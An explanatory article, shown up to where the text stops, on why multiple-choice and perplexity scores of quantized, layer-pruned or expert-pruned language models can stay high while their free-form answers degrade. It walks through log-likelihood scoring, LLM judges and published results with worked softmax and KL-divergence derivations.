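# Why multiple-choice scores can stay up while free-form answers collapse in altered language models

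## How language models are scored by multiple choice and by conversation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers often alter a model after training. They shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, combine parts of it, or try to remove dangerous or private knowledge. They then compare it with the original, very often on multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark those quickly and without dispute. Researchers have recorded cases in which the altered model keeps a respectable multiple-choice score but produces loops or nonsense when it answers in its own words. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose learned numbers (the weights, or parameters) anyone can download. The models studied mostly have between 2 and 70 billion parameters, though a few have up to a trillion.

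A perturbation is any alteration to a model's weights or outputs. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, and sometimes also the activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it runs. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses the common shorthand W8A16 for 8-bit weights with 16-bit activations. Weight pruning sets to zero the individual weights that seem to matter least.

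Layer removal is coarser. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer then processes each position separately. Layer removal can delete whole blocks, or only some of the attention or MLP layers. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP layer with many parallel subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Expert pruning deletes some experts, and expert merging replaces a group of experts with one whose weights are an average of theirs.

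Unlearning, usually done through further training, is meant to remove one chosen body of knowledge and leave the rest intact, whereas compression is meant to preserve all of the model's behaviour. Some experiments also add random noise, which is useful because the experimenter knows its exact size.

### From logits to text

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through its layers. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, write the last step as z = Wh: a matrix W multiplies the final vector h and yields one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

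$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the first token has a probability of 67% at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 0.5 and 51% at temperature 2.

A decoding method is the rule that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that temperature links the two. A temperature near 0 gives greedy decoding, a temperature of 1 gives the model's own distribution, and a temperature far above 1 approaches a uniform draw over the whole vocabulary. Common variants of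 sampling discard improbable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold. Beam search, which is related to greedy decoding, extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable.

The output token then joins the input, and the network runs again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 such steps, and from the second step on, the input includes the network's own earlier output. Generation ends when the model produces a special stop token or reaches a length limit.

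Undamaged models can also go wrong when they generate text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetition "text degeneration". In its examples, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over under beam search and drifted into gibberish under unrestricted sampling. A score on generated text therefore depends on both the model and the decoding method, so a comparison between an original and an altered model is fair only if both use the same decoding method.

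The network can also be run with teacher forcing, which keeps its own choices out of the context. The tester supplies a fixed text and looks at the probability the model gives to each token, given the correct preceding tokens. Even if the model would have chosen a wrong word at position 10, it predicts position 11 with the correct word in place. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) defines teacher forcing for training, where the model learns to predict each token from the true preceding tokens, but the same method works for scoring. It also takes little compute, because a transformer computes its predictions for every position of a supplied text in a single pass.

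### Log-likelihood scoring

Most of the multiple-choice scores in this field come from teacher forcing. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how they implemented it in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing library. Let x be the prompt and y a candidate answer of m tokens.

1. Join x and y into one sequence and drop the last token of y, since nothing after it needs predicting.
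2. Run the model once on the sequence and keep the logits at the m positions that predict the tokens of y.
3. Apply softmax and take logarithms, which gives a log-probability for every vocabulary token at each of those positions.
4. Pick out the log-probabilities of the tokens that y really contains, and add them up:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_0,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The tester repeats this for every option and counts the one with the highest total as the model's answer. The model generates no text. The method requires log-probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide, and this is one reason most of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

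The candidates can be letters or whole answers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known test that uses letters. It consists of exam and practice questions in 57 subjects. The prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved examples, and then gives the new question with its four options and the word "Answer:". The prediction is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability. Because each candidate is a single token, one run of the model is enough to score a question.

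In the other form, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester scores the full text of each answer as a continuation. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cloze formulation. It also describes a hybrid that lists the options in the prompt but still scores their full texts. Each token adds its log-probability, a negative number, to the answer's total, so longer answers tend to score lower. The usual correction is to divide the total by the answer's length in tokens, characters or bytes. A less common one is to subtract the log-probability the answer has without the question, so that a stock phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

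This example uses invented numbers to show how a model is scored by multiple choice and by conversation. The question is why ice floats on water, and the correct option is B, "It is less dense than liquid water."

Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives the letters A to D logits of 14.0, 15.2, 12.1 and 13.0. B is highest, and the item counts as right. The margin, the gap between the best and second-best candidates, is 1.2 logits. Softmax over these four numbers alone gives A 20.7%, B 68.6%, C 3.1% and D 7.6%, a margin of about 48 percentage points. The rest of the vocabulary doesn't affect the score. The model would produce "B" with a probability of 62% if the four letters together held 90% of the full distribution, and 0.7% if they held 1%, but the item counts as right in both cases.

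For the cloze form, the tester removes the options from the prompt and scores each full answer:

| Option | Tokens | Sum of log-probabilities | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. It is cold. | 4 | −5.2 | −1.30 | −0.47 |
| B. It is less dense than liquid water. | 8 | −6.2 | −0.78 | −0.18 |
| C. It contains salt. | 4 | −8.2 | −2.05 | −0.48 |
| D. It repels the water beneath it. | 7 | −11.2 | −1.60 | −0.36 |

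Option A has the highest raw sum only because it is short, so the model gets the item wrong. B scores highest under either kind of normalisation. The table doesn't show what the model would write in a free-form answer. All four options begin with "It", so if the model slightly prefers to open with "Because", greedy decoding will produce none of them.

### What 25% means

The floor of a multiple-choice test is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and 20% with five. A model whose preferences are unrelated to the correct answers scores about this much, and so does a model that always prefers the letter A, if each letter is correct equally often. A score of zero would be a sign of knowledge, because a model would have to recognise the right answers to avoid them all. Small departures from 25% on a four-option test are luck. The standard error for guessing is about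 0.4 percentage points on the 14,079 questions of the MMLU test set and about 2 percentage points on a test of 500 questions.

Since the scale effectively starts at 25, raw percentages make losses look smaller than they are. Qian and colleagues include among their options a rescaling that maps chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

$$r=\frac{y-b}{1-b}$$

The rescaled score is (y − b)/(1 − b), where y is the accuracy and b is the chance level, and any accuracy below chance counts as 0. On a test with four options per question, where chance is 25%, a fall in accuracy from 65% to 45% removes less than a third of the raw score but halves the rescaled score, from 0.53 to 0.27.

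A model that scores at chance on a multiple-choice test may still have knowledge that it doesn't show in that format. The letter format seems to have held back the undamaged model Falcon-7B in tests by Biderman and colleagues. On a set of hard science questions (the Challenge part of the ARC benchmark), it scored 25.9%, close to chance, when it had to choose among letters, and 40.2% when the testers scored whole answers.

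Scores a little above the floor also call for caution. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a classifier on MMLU's answer options without showing it the questions, and it reached 39%. The wrong options evidently differ from the right ones in ways unrelated to the question. The classifier was trained specifically for this task, and the researchers note that a language model that sees the question need not use such shortcuts. Still, an MMLU score in the thirties is weak evidence that a model knows anything about the subjects.

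### Perplexity

Developers who compress models often report perplexity beside multiple-choice accuracy, or in place of it. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) describes it as the usual yardstick for quantized models, and *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), on compressed models for finance, gives the practical reason, which is that it needs no labelled answers. The tester takes an ordinary text of N tokens, often from Wikipedia, and computes

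$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every token of the text a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, but an altered model normally keeps the original's tokenizer, so its perplexity can be compared with the original's.

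Perplexity is closely related to the cloze score, although it is usually computed on running text. The per-token column in the table above is the negative logarithm of each option's perplexity, which is about 2.2 for option B and about 3.7 for option A. Choosing the option with the best normalised score is therefore the same as choosing the one with the lowest perplexity. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) classes perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy together as discriminative metrics, because both come from the probabilities of supplied text and neither requires the model to generate a token. A generative metric scores text that the model itself has written. A good perplexity and a good multiple-choice score are thus not independent evidence, and both leave the generation loop untested. The same is true of KL divergence and total variation when evaluators use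 them to compare the two models' probabilities on a fixed text.

### MT-Bench and the LLM judge

Free-form answers can't be checked against an answer key, because a good reply can take many forms. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used another language model, an LLM judge, to score them. Their MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. For one question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. Because the second turn depends on the model's first answer, a poor first answer can make the second worse.

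The judge, GPT-4 in the original version, receives the question, the answer and instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It writes a short explanation and then gives a mark from 1 to 10. For the second turn, it receives the whole conversation and focuses on the second answer. For mathematics problems, the prompt can also include a reference solution. The model's score is the average of its 160 marks.

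The lowest possible average is therefore 1, not 0, and a model gets it only if the judge gives every answer the lowest mark. Guessing does not raise the score. Zheng and colleagues reported 8.99 for GPT-4 itself and 2.61 for LLaMA-13B, an unaltered model that had not been trained for conversation. A low score can mean that a model was never trained to chat, so an altered model's score means little without the original's for comparison.

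Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge by converting its marks into preferences between pairs of answers and comparing these with the choices of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of first-turn answers, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. When GPT-4 instead compared two answers directly, agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in quality between the two models grew, which suggests that it can tell a working model from a broken one.

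"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested model judges on 23 answers padded by restating the items of a list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases and GPT-4 in 2, so a weak judge may score a repetitive model too highly. GPT-4 also accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics question in 14 of 20 trials, though a reference solution cut that to 3. According to the paper, absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. The original and altered models therefore need the same judge, and a difference of a few tenths of a point between two papers may come from the judge alone.

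Some generative tests need no judge. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval consists of small programming tasks that a computer checks by running the code. Guessing earns a score of practically zero on these tests, because a model is very unlikely to produce the right number or a working program by luck. Biderman and colleagues point out that a script that extracts the final answer from a model's text may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. A zero can therefore mean that the model cannot do the arithmetic, or only that it no longer writes its answer in the format the script is written to find.

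## Recorded cases in which the two scores separate

Some of the clearest cases come from layer removal. He and colleagues made two smaller versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 transformer blocks, by removing eight attention layers from one and eight MLP layers from the other. They removed the layers that seemed to matter least on 128 passages of web text and did not retrain the models afterwards. They gave the original and both smaller versions five multiple-choice tests, scored by log-likelihood, and five tests that require a written answer.

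| | Original | Without 8 MLP layers | Without 8 attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 7.1 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
| BoolQ | 85.9 | 78.2 | 86.0 |
| RTE | 72.9 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| Winogrande | 78.8 | 71.1 | 80.0 |
| **Multiple-choice average** | **69.3** | **64.3** | **69.8** |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 0.0 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
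| HumanEval | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open | 27.9 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
| NarrativeQA | 16.3 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| **Written average** | **22.3** | **0.8** | **13.2** |

BoolQ, RTE and Winogrande have two options per question, while MMLU and OpenBookQA have four. Among the tests with written answers, MBPP has small Python tasks, NarrativeQA has questions about stories, and NQ-Open has factual questions with short answers.

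Without the eight MLP layers, the multiple-choice average fell by five points and the written average fell almost to zero. After correction for chance, the share of the MMLU score that survived is

$$\frac{59.1-25}{62.1-25}=\frac{34.1}{37.1}\approx 0.92$$

The same calculation gives 97% for RTE, 79% for BoolQ, 74% for OpenBookQA and 73% for Winogrande. Guessing would average 40% across the five tests, so the changed model kept about 83% of the original's above-chance score. On the written tests it kept less than 4%. Correcting for guessing makes the multiple-choice loss look more serious than the five-point drop suggests, but it is still far smaller than the loss on the written tests.

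The original Mistral solved only about eight of HumanEval's 164 tasks, so a fall to zero there is weak evidence. GSM8K provides much stronger evidence, because the original solved nearly half of more than 1,300 problems and the version without MLP layers solved none.

Removing attention layers had a less uniform effect. The multiple-choice average rose by half a point, which is too little to count as an improvement. The model kept about three quarters of its score on GSM8K and on NQ-Open, and somewhat more than half on NarrativeQA, but it lost nearly all its ability to write working programs. The average of 13.2 hides this spread. (The five printed scores actually average 13.4.)

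He and colleagues also tested E5-Mistral, a search model that turns texts into vectors and compares them, a task that also needs no generated text. The model's average score over 13 search tests fell from 58.9 to 56.8 when eight MLP layers were removed and to 53.4 when eight attention layers were removed. The MLP removal that wiped out Mistral's written answers therefore hurt search less than the attention removal did.

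### What the broken text looks like

The paper's samples of damaged output come from a different model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt was a school arithmetic problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and it asked for the total. The original model answered 72 with correct working, as did a version with four attention layers removed and another with four MLP layers removed.

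With eight attention layers removed, the answer opened with "Let's denote the number of clips Alicia" and then broke down into symbols, long strings of digits and a timestamp. With eight MLP layers removed, the first few words looked like the start of a normal solution, but the text continued with "the result of first you and your a year" and ended by repeating "and your".

He et al. report that the Qwen version without eight attention layers still performed comparably to the original on tests that need no generation. The samples contain no correct answer that a scoring script could have missed. This makes it unlikely that the zeros in the Mistral table are a formatting artefact, but does not rule it out, because the samples cover only one question and come from a different model.

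Pruning individual weights can also separate the two scores, as removing layers does. When the same researchers set half of the individual weights to zero, scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, fell only mildly. GSM8K scores fell sharply, and they fell further when the researchers removed the weights in a fixed pattern, such as two out of every four.

### Mixture-of-experts models

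Lasby and colleagues tested much larger models, from 21 billion to a trillion parameters. They removed or merged a quarter or half of the experts, again without retraining. All their methods depend on calibration data, which is text they run through the original model to find which experts matter or which resemble each other.

They compared three ways of pruning experts. Frequency pruning deletes the experts that the router chose least often. Expert activation norm (EAN) adds up the size of each expert's outputs and deletes the experts with the smallest totals. REAP, their own method, weights the size of an expert's output by the importance the router gave it, and averages only over the tokens for which the router chose that expert. REAP can therefore keep an expert that is rarely chosen but important when it is. They also tested two ways of merging experts. M-SMoE groups experts that the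 router uses in similar ways, and HC-SMoE groups experts whose average outputs are similar.

After HC-SMoE merged half the experts of Qwen3-30B, the model's average score on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 0.721 to 0.542. Its score on 146 creative-writing prompts from WildBench, judged by GPT-4o, fell from 0.811 to 0.008.

These two results probably come from different checkpoints (saved sets of weights). Lasby and colleagues calibrated on programming data for the multiple-choice and coding tests, and on stories for the creative-writing test. HC-SMoE can group experts differently when the calibration data changes, which produces a different checkpoint. The version calibrated on programming data could still write code, scoring 0.364 on coding against the original's 0.558. The creative-writing figure also rests on a single calibration run, and HC-SMoE did far better on another model,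 GLM-4.5-Air, where the writing score fell only from 0.839 to 0.593. The 0.008 is a real measurement of a model that couldn't write stories, but it shouldn't be paired with the 0.542 as if both were known to come from the same model.

Qwen3-Coder-480B offers a sounder comparison, because the researchers calibrated their largest models on the same mixture of data. After frequency pruning removed half of its experts, its multiple-choice average fell from 0.750 to 0.506. Its score on Eval+, which averages stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP, fell from 0.841 to 0.007, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, fell from 0.540 to zero.

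The average multiple-choice score made the pruned model look less damaged than it was. Guessing would average about 34% on these eight tests, so the model kept only about 40% of its above-chance score. It scored 0.314 on the hard science questions of ARC-Challenge and 0.262 on OpenBookQA, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score of 0.791 on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, raised the average. An evaluator who compared each test score with chance would have known that something was badly wrong, but not that the model could no longer write a program.

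### The same pruning with different calibration text

The two scores separate most clearly in the paper's comparison of two calibration datasets. Lasby and colleagues compressed Qwen3-30B by a quarter with all five methods, first using programming data and then C4, a large collection of general web text. Within each set of results, the multiple-choice and coding scores come from models compressed with the same calibration data.

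| Method | Multiple choice, programming data | Eval+, programming data | Multiple choice, C4 | Eval+, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.814 | 0.721 | 0.814 |
| Frequency pruning | 0.600 | 0.805 | 0.709 | 0.000 |
| EAN pruning | 0.603 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.000 |
| REAP pruning | 0.665 | 0.797 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| M-SMoE merging | 0.558 | 0.781 | 0.708 | 0.000 |
| HC-SMoE merging | 0.674 | 0.752 | 0.641 | 0.788 |

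Multiple-choice and programming scores ranked two pruned versions of Qwen3-30B in opposite orders. After frequency pruning with C4, the model kept about 97% of its above-chance multiple-choice score but solved no programming tasks. After the same pruning with programming data, it lost about a third of its above-chance multiple-choice score but programmed almost as well as before.

Lasby and colleagues report that most of the models calibrated on C4 failed to produce coherent output on the coding tests, a much more serious failure than a misplaced bracket or a missing code marker. They used greedy decoding for this model's coding tests, so an unlucky random draw can't explain the result.

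The result doesn't extend to every method or model. REAP and HC-SMoE both preserved most of Qwen3-30B's coding ability when calibrated on C4, and HC-SMoE did slightly better with C4 than with programming data. Mixtral-8x7B, an older model with eight large experts per layer, also held up better than Qwen3-30B, which has 128 small ones. Frequency pruning with C4 lowered Mixtral's Eval+ score from 0.469 to 0.370 when it removed a quarter of the experts, and to 0.156 when it removed half.

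### Quantization usually does less damage

Doubts about low-compute metrics predate these experiments. Jaiswal and colleagues built LLM-KICK (2024), a benchmark for compressed models, from existing datasets, and Lasby and colleagues cite their work as a demonstration that perplexity can mislead. However, early evidence on how quantization affects conversation suggests a modest loss.

Dutta and colleagues quantized five chat models from the Llama-2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 grade their answers on MT-Bench. They reported scores for 28 combinations of model and quantization method. The largest drop was about 0.6 points, when a 4-bit method called GPTQ lowered Llama-2-70B-chat's score from 7.43 to 6.80. Five combinations scored higher than the original model, one of them by 0.35, and the researchers attributed such gains to GPT-4's inaccuracy as a judge.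 No quantized model scored below 5.7, whereas some models fall to the minimum score of 1 after unlearning.

GPT-4's scores may understate the damage. Dutta and colleagues read the answers of Llama-2-70B-chat themselves and found problems with the quantized versions on about 30 questions. The 4-bit version ignored an instruction to begin a story with a particular sentence, and it included books from 1954 in a list meant only for those published after 1980. It also rambled more than the original, and the 8-bit version fell somewhere between the two. GPT-4 had deducted only about 0.4 points, and MMLU accuracy had changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers acknowledge that their reading was subjective. Still, this is the same kind of gap as in the pruned models, though much smaller, since the answers were worse but remained readable. Scores fell more on the second turn of the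 conversation than on the first, with a loss of up to 10% for this model.

A broader 2025 study, *Exploring the Trade-Offs* by Lee, Park and colleagues, applied four quantization methods to chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, scores fell most in coding and the sciences, while the reasoning score rose by about a point. The researchers checked answers by hand and concluded that GPT-4, which graded the answers, tended to reward the shorter ones that quantized models often gave. It had also accepted a wrong answer to one reasoning question. In coding, it often deducted marks because a program had fewer examples or comments. A one-point rise in a category therefore does not prove better reasoning, and a fall of similar size deserves some of the same caution.

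Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the same study, is an exception to the mild pattern. After 4-bit GPTQ quantization, it fell from 45.4% to 40.2% on MMLU and from 33.4% to 8.0% on GSM8K. It kept 74% of its above-chance MMLU score but only 24% of its GSM8K score. With AWQ, another 4-bit method, it scored 40.5% on MMLU and 18.0% on GSM8K. The two versions are only 0.3 points apart on MMLU, but the AWQ version solves more than twice as many GSM8K problems. The 3-billion-parameter model in the same family lost only about four points on GSM8K with GPTQ, so size seems to offer some protection.

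It doesn't offer complete protection. The 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 scored 72.9 after 4-bit GPTQ and 47.5 after AWQ on IFEval, a test of whether written answers obey instructions that a program can check. Both versions scored about 86% on MMLU. (The comparison between the two is safer than a comparison with the original, because Lee and colleagues did not have the computing time to measure the original themselves.)

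The effect of quantization also depends on the number of bits. Lasby and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B scored 81.4% on Eval+ at 16 bits, 80.5% at 4 bits and 28.6% at 2 bits. The claim that quantization is mild therefore applies to 4 to 8 bits, and it is less dependable for very small models. One plausible reason quantization does less damage than pruning, given by He and colleagues, is that it replaces each weight with an approximation, while pruning removes weights entirely. In their measurements on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the quantization method AWQ shifted the model's outputs less than either layer removal or weight pruning.

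### When the gap runs the other way

In some models the multiple-choice score collapses while the free-form score holds. When half the experts in Qwen3-30B were pruned with REAP, calibrated on programming data, the multiple-choice average fell from 0.721 to 0.503, and MMLU alone fell from 0.779 to 0.496. The coding average fell only from 0.558 to 0.541. After correction for chance, the model kept about 42% of its multiple-choice score and 97% of its coding score.

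The choice of calibration data explains at least part of this. REAP was calibrated on programming data, which identified the experts that matter for programming but gave no basis for keeping those that matter for law or medicine. With C4 as the calibration data, the same method at the same compression scored 0.580 on multiple choice and only 0.217 on coding.

Kimi-K2, the trillion-parameter model in the study, shows a more extreme reversal. EAN pruning of half its experts cut its MMLU score from 0.872 to 0.324, leaving about 12% of the above-chance score. On SWE-bench Verified, the pruned model scored 0.576, against 0.554 for the original. The small gain is probably noise, but a model that had lost nearly all its measured exam knowledge could still navigate a software project, edit the code and produce a repair that passed the tests, which takes many steps of generation. REAP pruning at the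 same level also gave 0.576 on SWE-bench Verified but 0.636 on MMLU, so the two pruned models had the same software repair score while their exam scores differed by more than 30 percentage points. The calibration mixture for these large models included records of software repair and tool use, which again favours the experts that such work needs.

A smaller reversal occurs under quantization. Lee and colleagues tried two 8-bit methods, SmoothQuant and FP8, on the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The SmoothQuant version scored almost 13 points lower than the FP8 version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test (73.3% against 85.9%), but less than 3 points lower on GSM8K, a test of written arithmetic (92.7% against 95.4%). They suspect that SmoothQuant, which was designed for models of up to about 175 billion parameters, did not suit a model so much larger.

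### What an explanation has to account for

Frequency pruning with C4 removed about 3% of Qwen3-30B's above-chance multiple-choice score and all its measured ability to program. Any explanation has to account for how the same change caused a small loss in one score and a total loss in the other. The greater difficulty of writing an answer than choosing one isn't enough, because a model would lose only some of its points on a test that was merely harder.

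An explanation also has to allow for multiple-choice scores falling while generation holds up. The pruned Kimi-K2 kept its software skills while its MMLU score fell towards chance. An explanation that covers only the loss of generation may still be correct for Mistral without its MLP layers, but it is incomplete for the expert-pruned models, where the calibration text can determine which score falls.

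The amount of alteration doesn't reliably predict either score. Eight attention layers hold only about 4% of Mistral's parameters, but removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's programming ability. Quantization to 4 bits alters weights throughout a network and usually lowers its MT-Bench score by a few tenths of a point. Answer length can't fully explain the losses either. Removing eight MLP layers from Mistral lowered its score on NQ-Open, where answers are only a few words long, from 27.9 to 2.0. With eight attention layers removed instead, the model kept three quarters of its score on GSM8K, which requires much longer answers.

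## First explanation: multiple choice reads a small and stable part of the output

Without its MLP layers, Mistral's MMLU score held up but its GSM8K score fell to zero. He et al. attribute results like this to the part of the output that each test uses. A letter-based test compares a few candidate tokens at one position, while a written answer depends on the most probable tokens in the whole vocabulary at every step. They argue that pruning badly disturbs the full distribution but mostly preserves the ranking of those few candidates.

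### From the hidden state to the probabilities

He et al. trace the effect of pruning through three spaces: the hidden states h that each layer passes to the next (the embedding space), the logits z = Wh, and the probabilities. Pruning shifts the hidden state by Δh, which shifts the logits by Δz = WΔh and so changes the probabilities.

They compare vectors before and after pruning by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For small shifts, their first theorem gives

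$$1-\cos(h,\,h+\Delta h)\approx\frac{\lVert\Delta h_{\perp}\rVert^2}{2\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

The double bars denote length, and Δh⊥ is the part of the shift at right angles to h. If that part is a tenth as long as h, the similarity falls by only 0.005. The same formula holds for logits, with z in place of h.

To measure the shifts, He and colleagues ran the original Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a text, replaced one layer with its pruned version, and compared that layer's output with the original. They multiplied both outputs by W to get logits, then applied softmax to get probabilities. They repeated this for every layer and every generation step, always with a context from the original model.

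The hidden states stayed very similar except at the first and last layers, and the logits were about as similar as the hidden states. But the probabilities fluctuated widely, and deeper layers generally caused larger shifts. He et al. conclude that softmax amplifies the small disturbance in the logits.

Their main result about the size of the shift follows from the softmax formula. Let p be the original distribution, q the changed one, Δz_i the change in the logit of token i, and T the temperature. Adding Δz_i to a logit multiplies that token's term in softmax by exp(Δz_i/T), so

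$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\Delta z_i/T}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\Delta z_j/T}}$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(p_i/q_i), with each token weighted by its original probability. Substituting the expression for q_i gives an exact result, in which E_p stands for an average with those weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}=-E_p\!\left[\frac{\Delta z}{T}\right]+\log E_p\!\left[e^{\Delta z/T}\right]$$

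When the changes are small, the last term is roughly the mean of Δz/T plus half its variance. The two means cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

Var_p(Δz) is the variance of the logit changes, again weighted by the original probabilities. The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At T = 1, a variance of 0.36 gives 0.36/2 = 0.18 nats.

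If two tokens are equally likely and one logit rises by 0.6 while the other falls by 0.6, the probabilities move from 50% each to about 77% and 23%. The variance of the logit change is 0.36, so the estimated KL divergence is half that, 0.18 nats, which is close to the exact value of 0.17 nats.

Doubling all the changes quadruples the estimate. Tokens with high original probability dominate it, while a token with a probability of one in a million contributes very little. He and colleagues derive a similar formula for the cosine similarity of the probabilities, with weights proportional to p_i², so the top tokens count even more. For most layers, both estimates closely followed the measured values.

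*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) converts KL divergence into changed tokens, which are easier to picture than nats. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. It uses teacher forcing to count token flips, the positions at which the most probable next token changes. Token flips grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, because a small perturbation shifts the margin between two tokens in proportion to its own size, while KL grows with the square of that size. The ratio varied with the model and the text. By these measurements, an average divergence of 0.18 nats corresponds to token flips at roughly 6% to 24% of positions.

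### Why the winning option can survive

He and colleagues then removed eight attention layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and gave the original and altered models multiple-choice prompts. The probabilities of the top tokens changed a great deal. The option letters usually ranked far below those tokens, and their log-probabilities followed a similar pattern in both models. The same letter often remained the most probable of the four.

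If no logit moves by more than ε, the top-ranked token stays on top whenever its margin over the runner-up exceeds 2ε. Suppose the four option letters have logits of 3.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and pruning moves each by at most 0.6. In the worst case, the highest logit falls to 2.4 and the second rises to 2.1, so the model's choice doesn't change. Now suppose that at some point in an open-ended answer, the two leading tokens have logits of 5.0 and 4.7. They switch places if the first falls by 0.2 and the second rises by 0.2.

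Real margins don't divide as neatly as in the example, where the letters have a wide margin and the open-ended position has a narrow one. Almeida Felicio found that most tokens in GSM8K solutions were nearly certain and that a few positions accounted for most of the divergence. Some multiple-choice questions also have narrow margins. A written answer is more exposed because it has many positions, and a change at one with a narrow margin can alter the text that follows.

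There is good evidence that margins determine which multiple-choice answers change. Dutta and colleagues define the top margin as the difference in probability between a model's best and second-best options. They gave Llama-2-70B-chat the MMLU questions and counted how many of six quantization methods changed each answer:

| Methods that changed the answer | Share of questions | Average top margin |
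|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.06 |

Almost no answer changed under all six. Dutta and colleagues also found that quantization moved the option probabilities by roughly the same amount whatever the margin, except for very confident answers, where they barely moved. The same amount of noise was therefore more likely to reverse answers with narrow margins.

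A wide margin protects the answer because, as Almeida Felicio proves, the answer can change only if the total variation between the original and altered distributions is at least half the original probability margin. At the average margin of 0.73, at least 36.5% of the probability would have to move between tokens to change the answer. At a margin of 0.06, moving 3% could be enough.

More recent tests also found that the decisions that changed were mostly ones where the original model was less confident. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) covers two decision models. Before quantization, the smaller one, Clef-flash, gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. These questions accounted for 98% to 100% of the changed decisions after 8-bit quantization and 86% to 90% after 4-bit quantization. One 4-bit version still changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions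 in which the original had been at least 90% confident.

Margins can also move without changing the answers. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), 4-bit quantization of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, shifted the scores for "yes" and "no" more than 8-bit quantization did, but only 265 of 9,000 answers changed.

### Changed answers that cancel out

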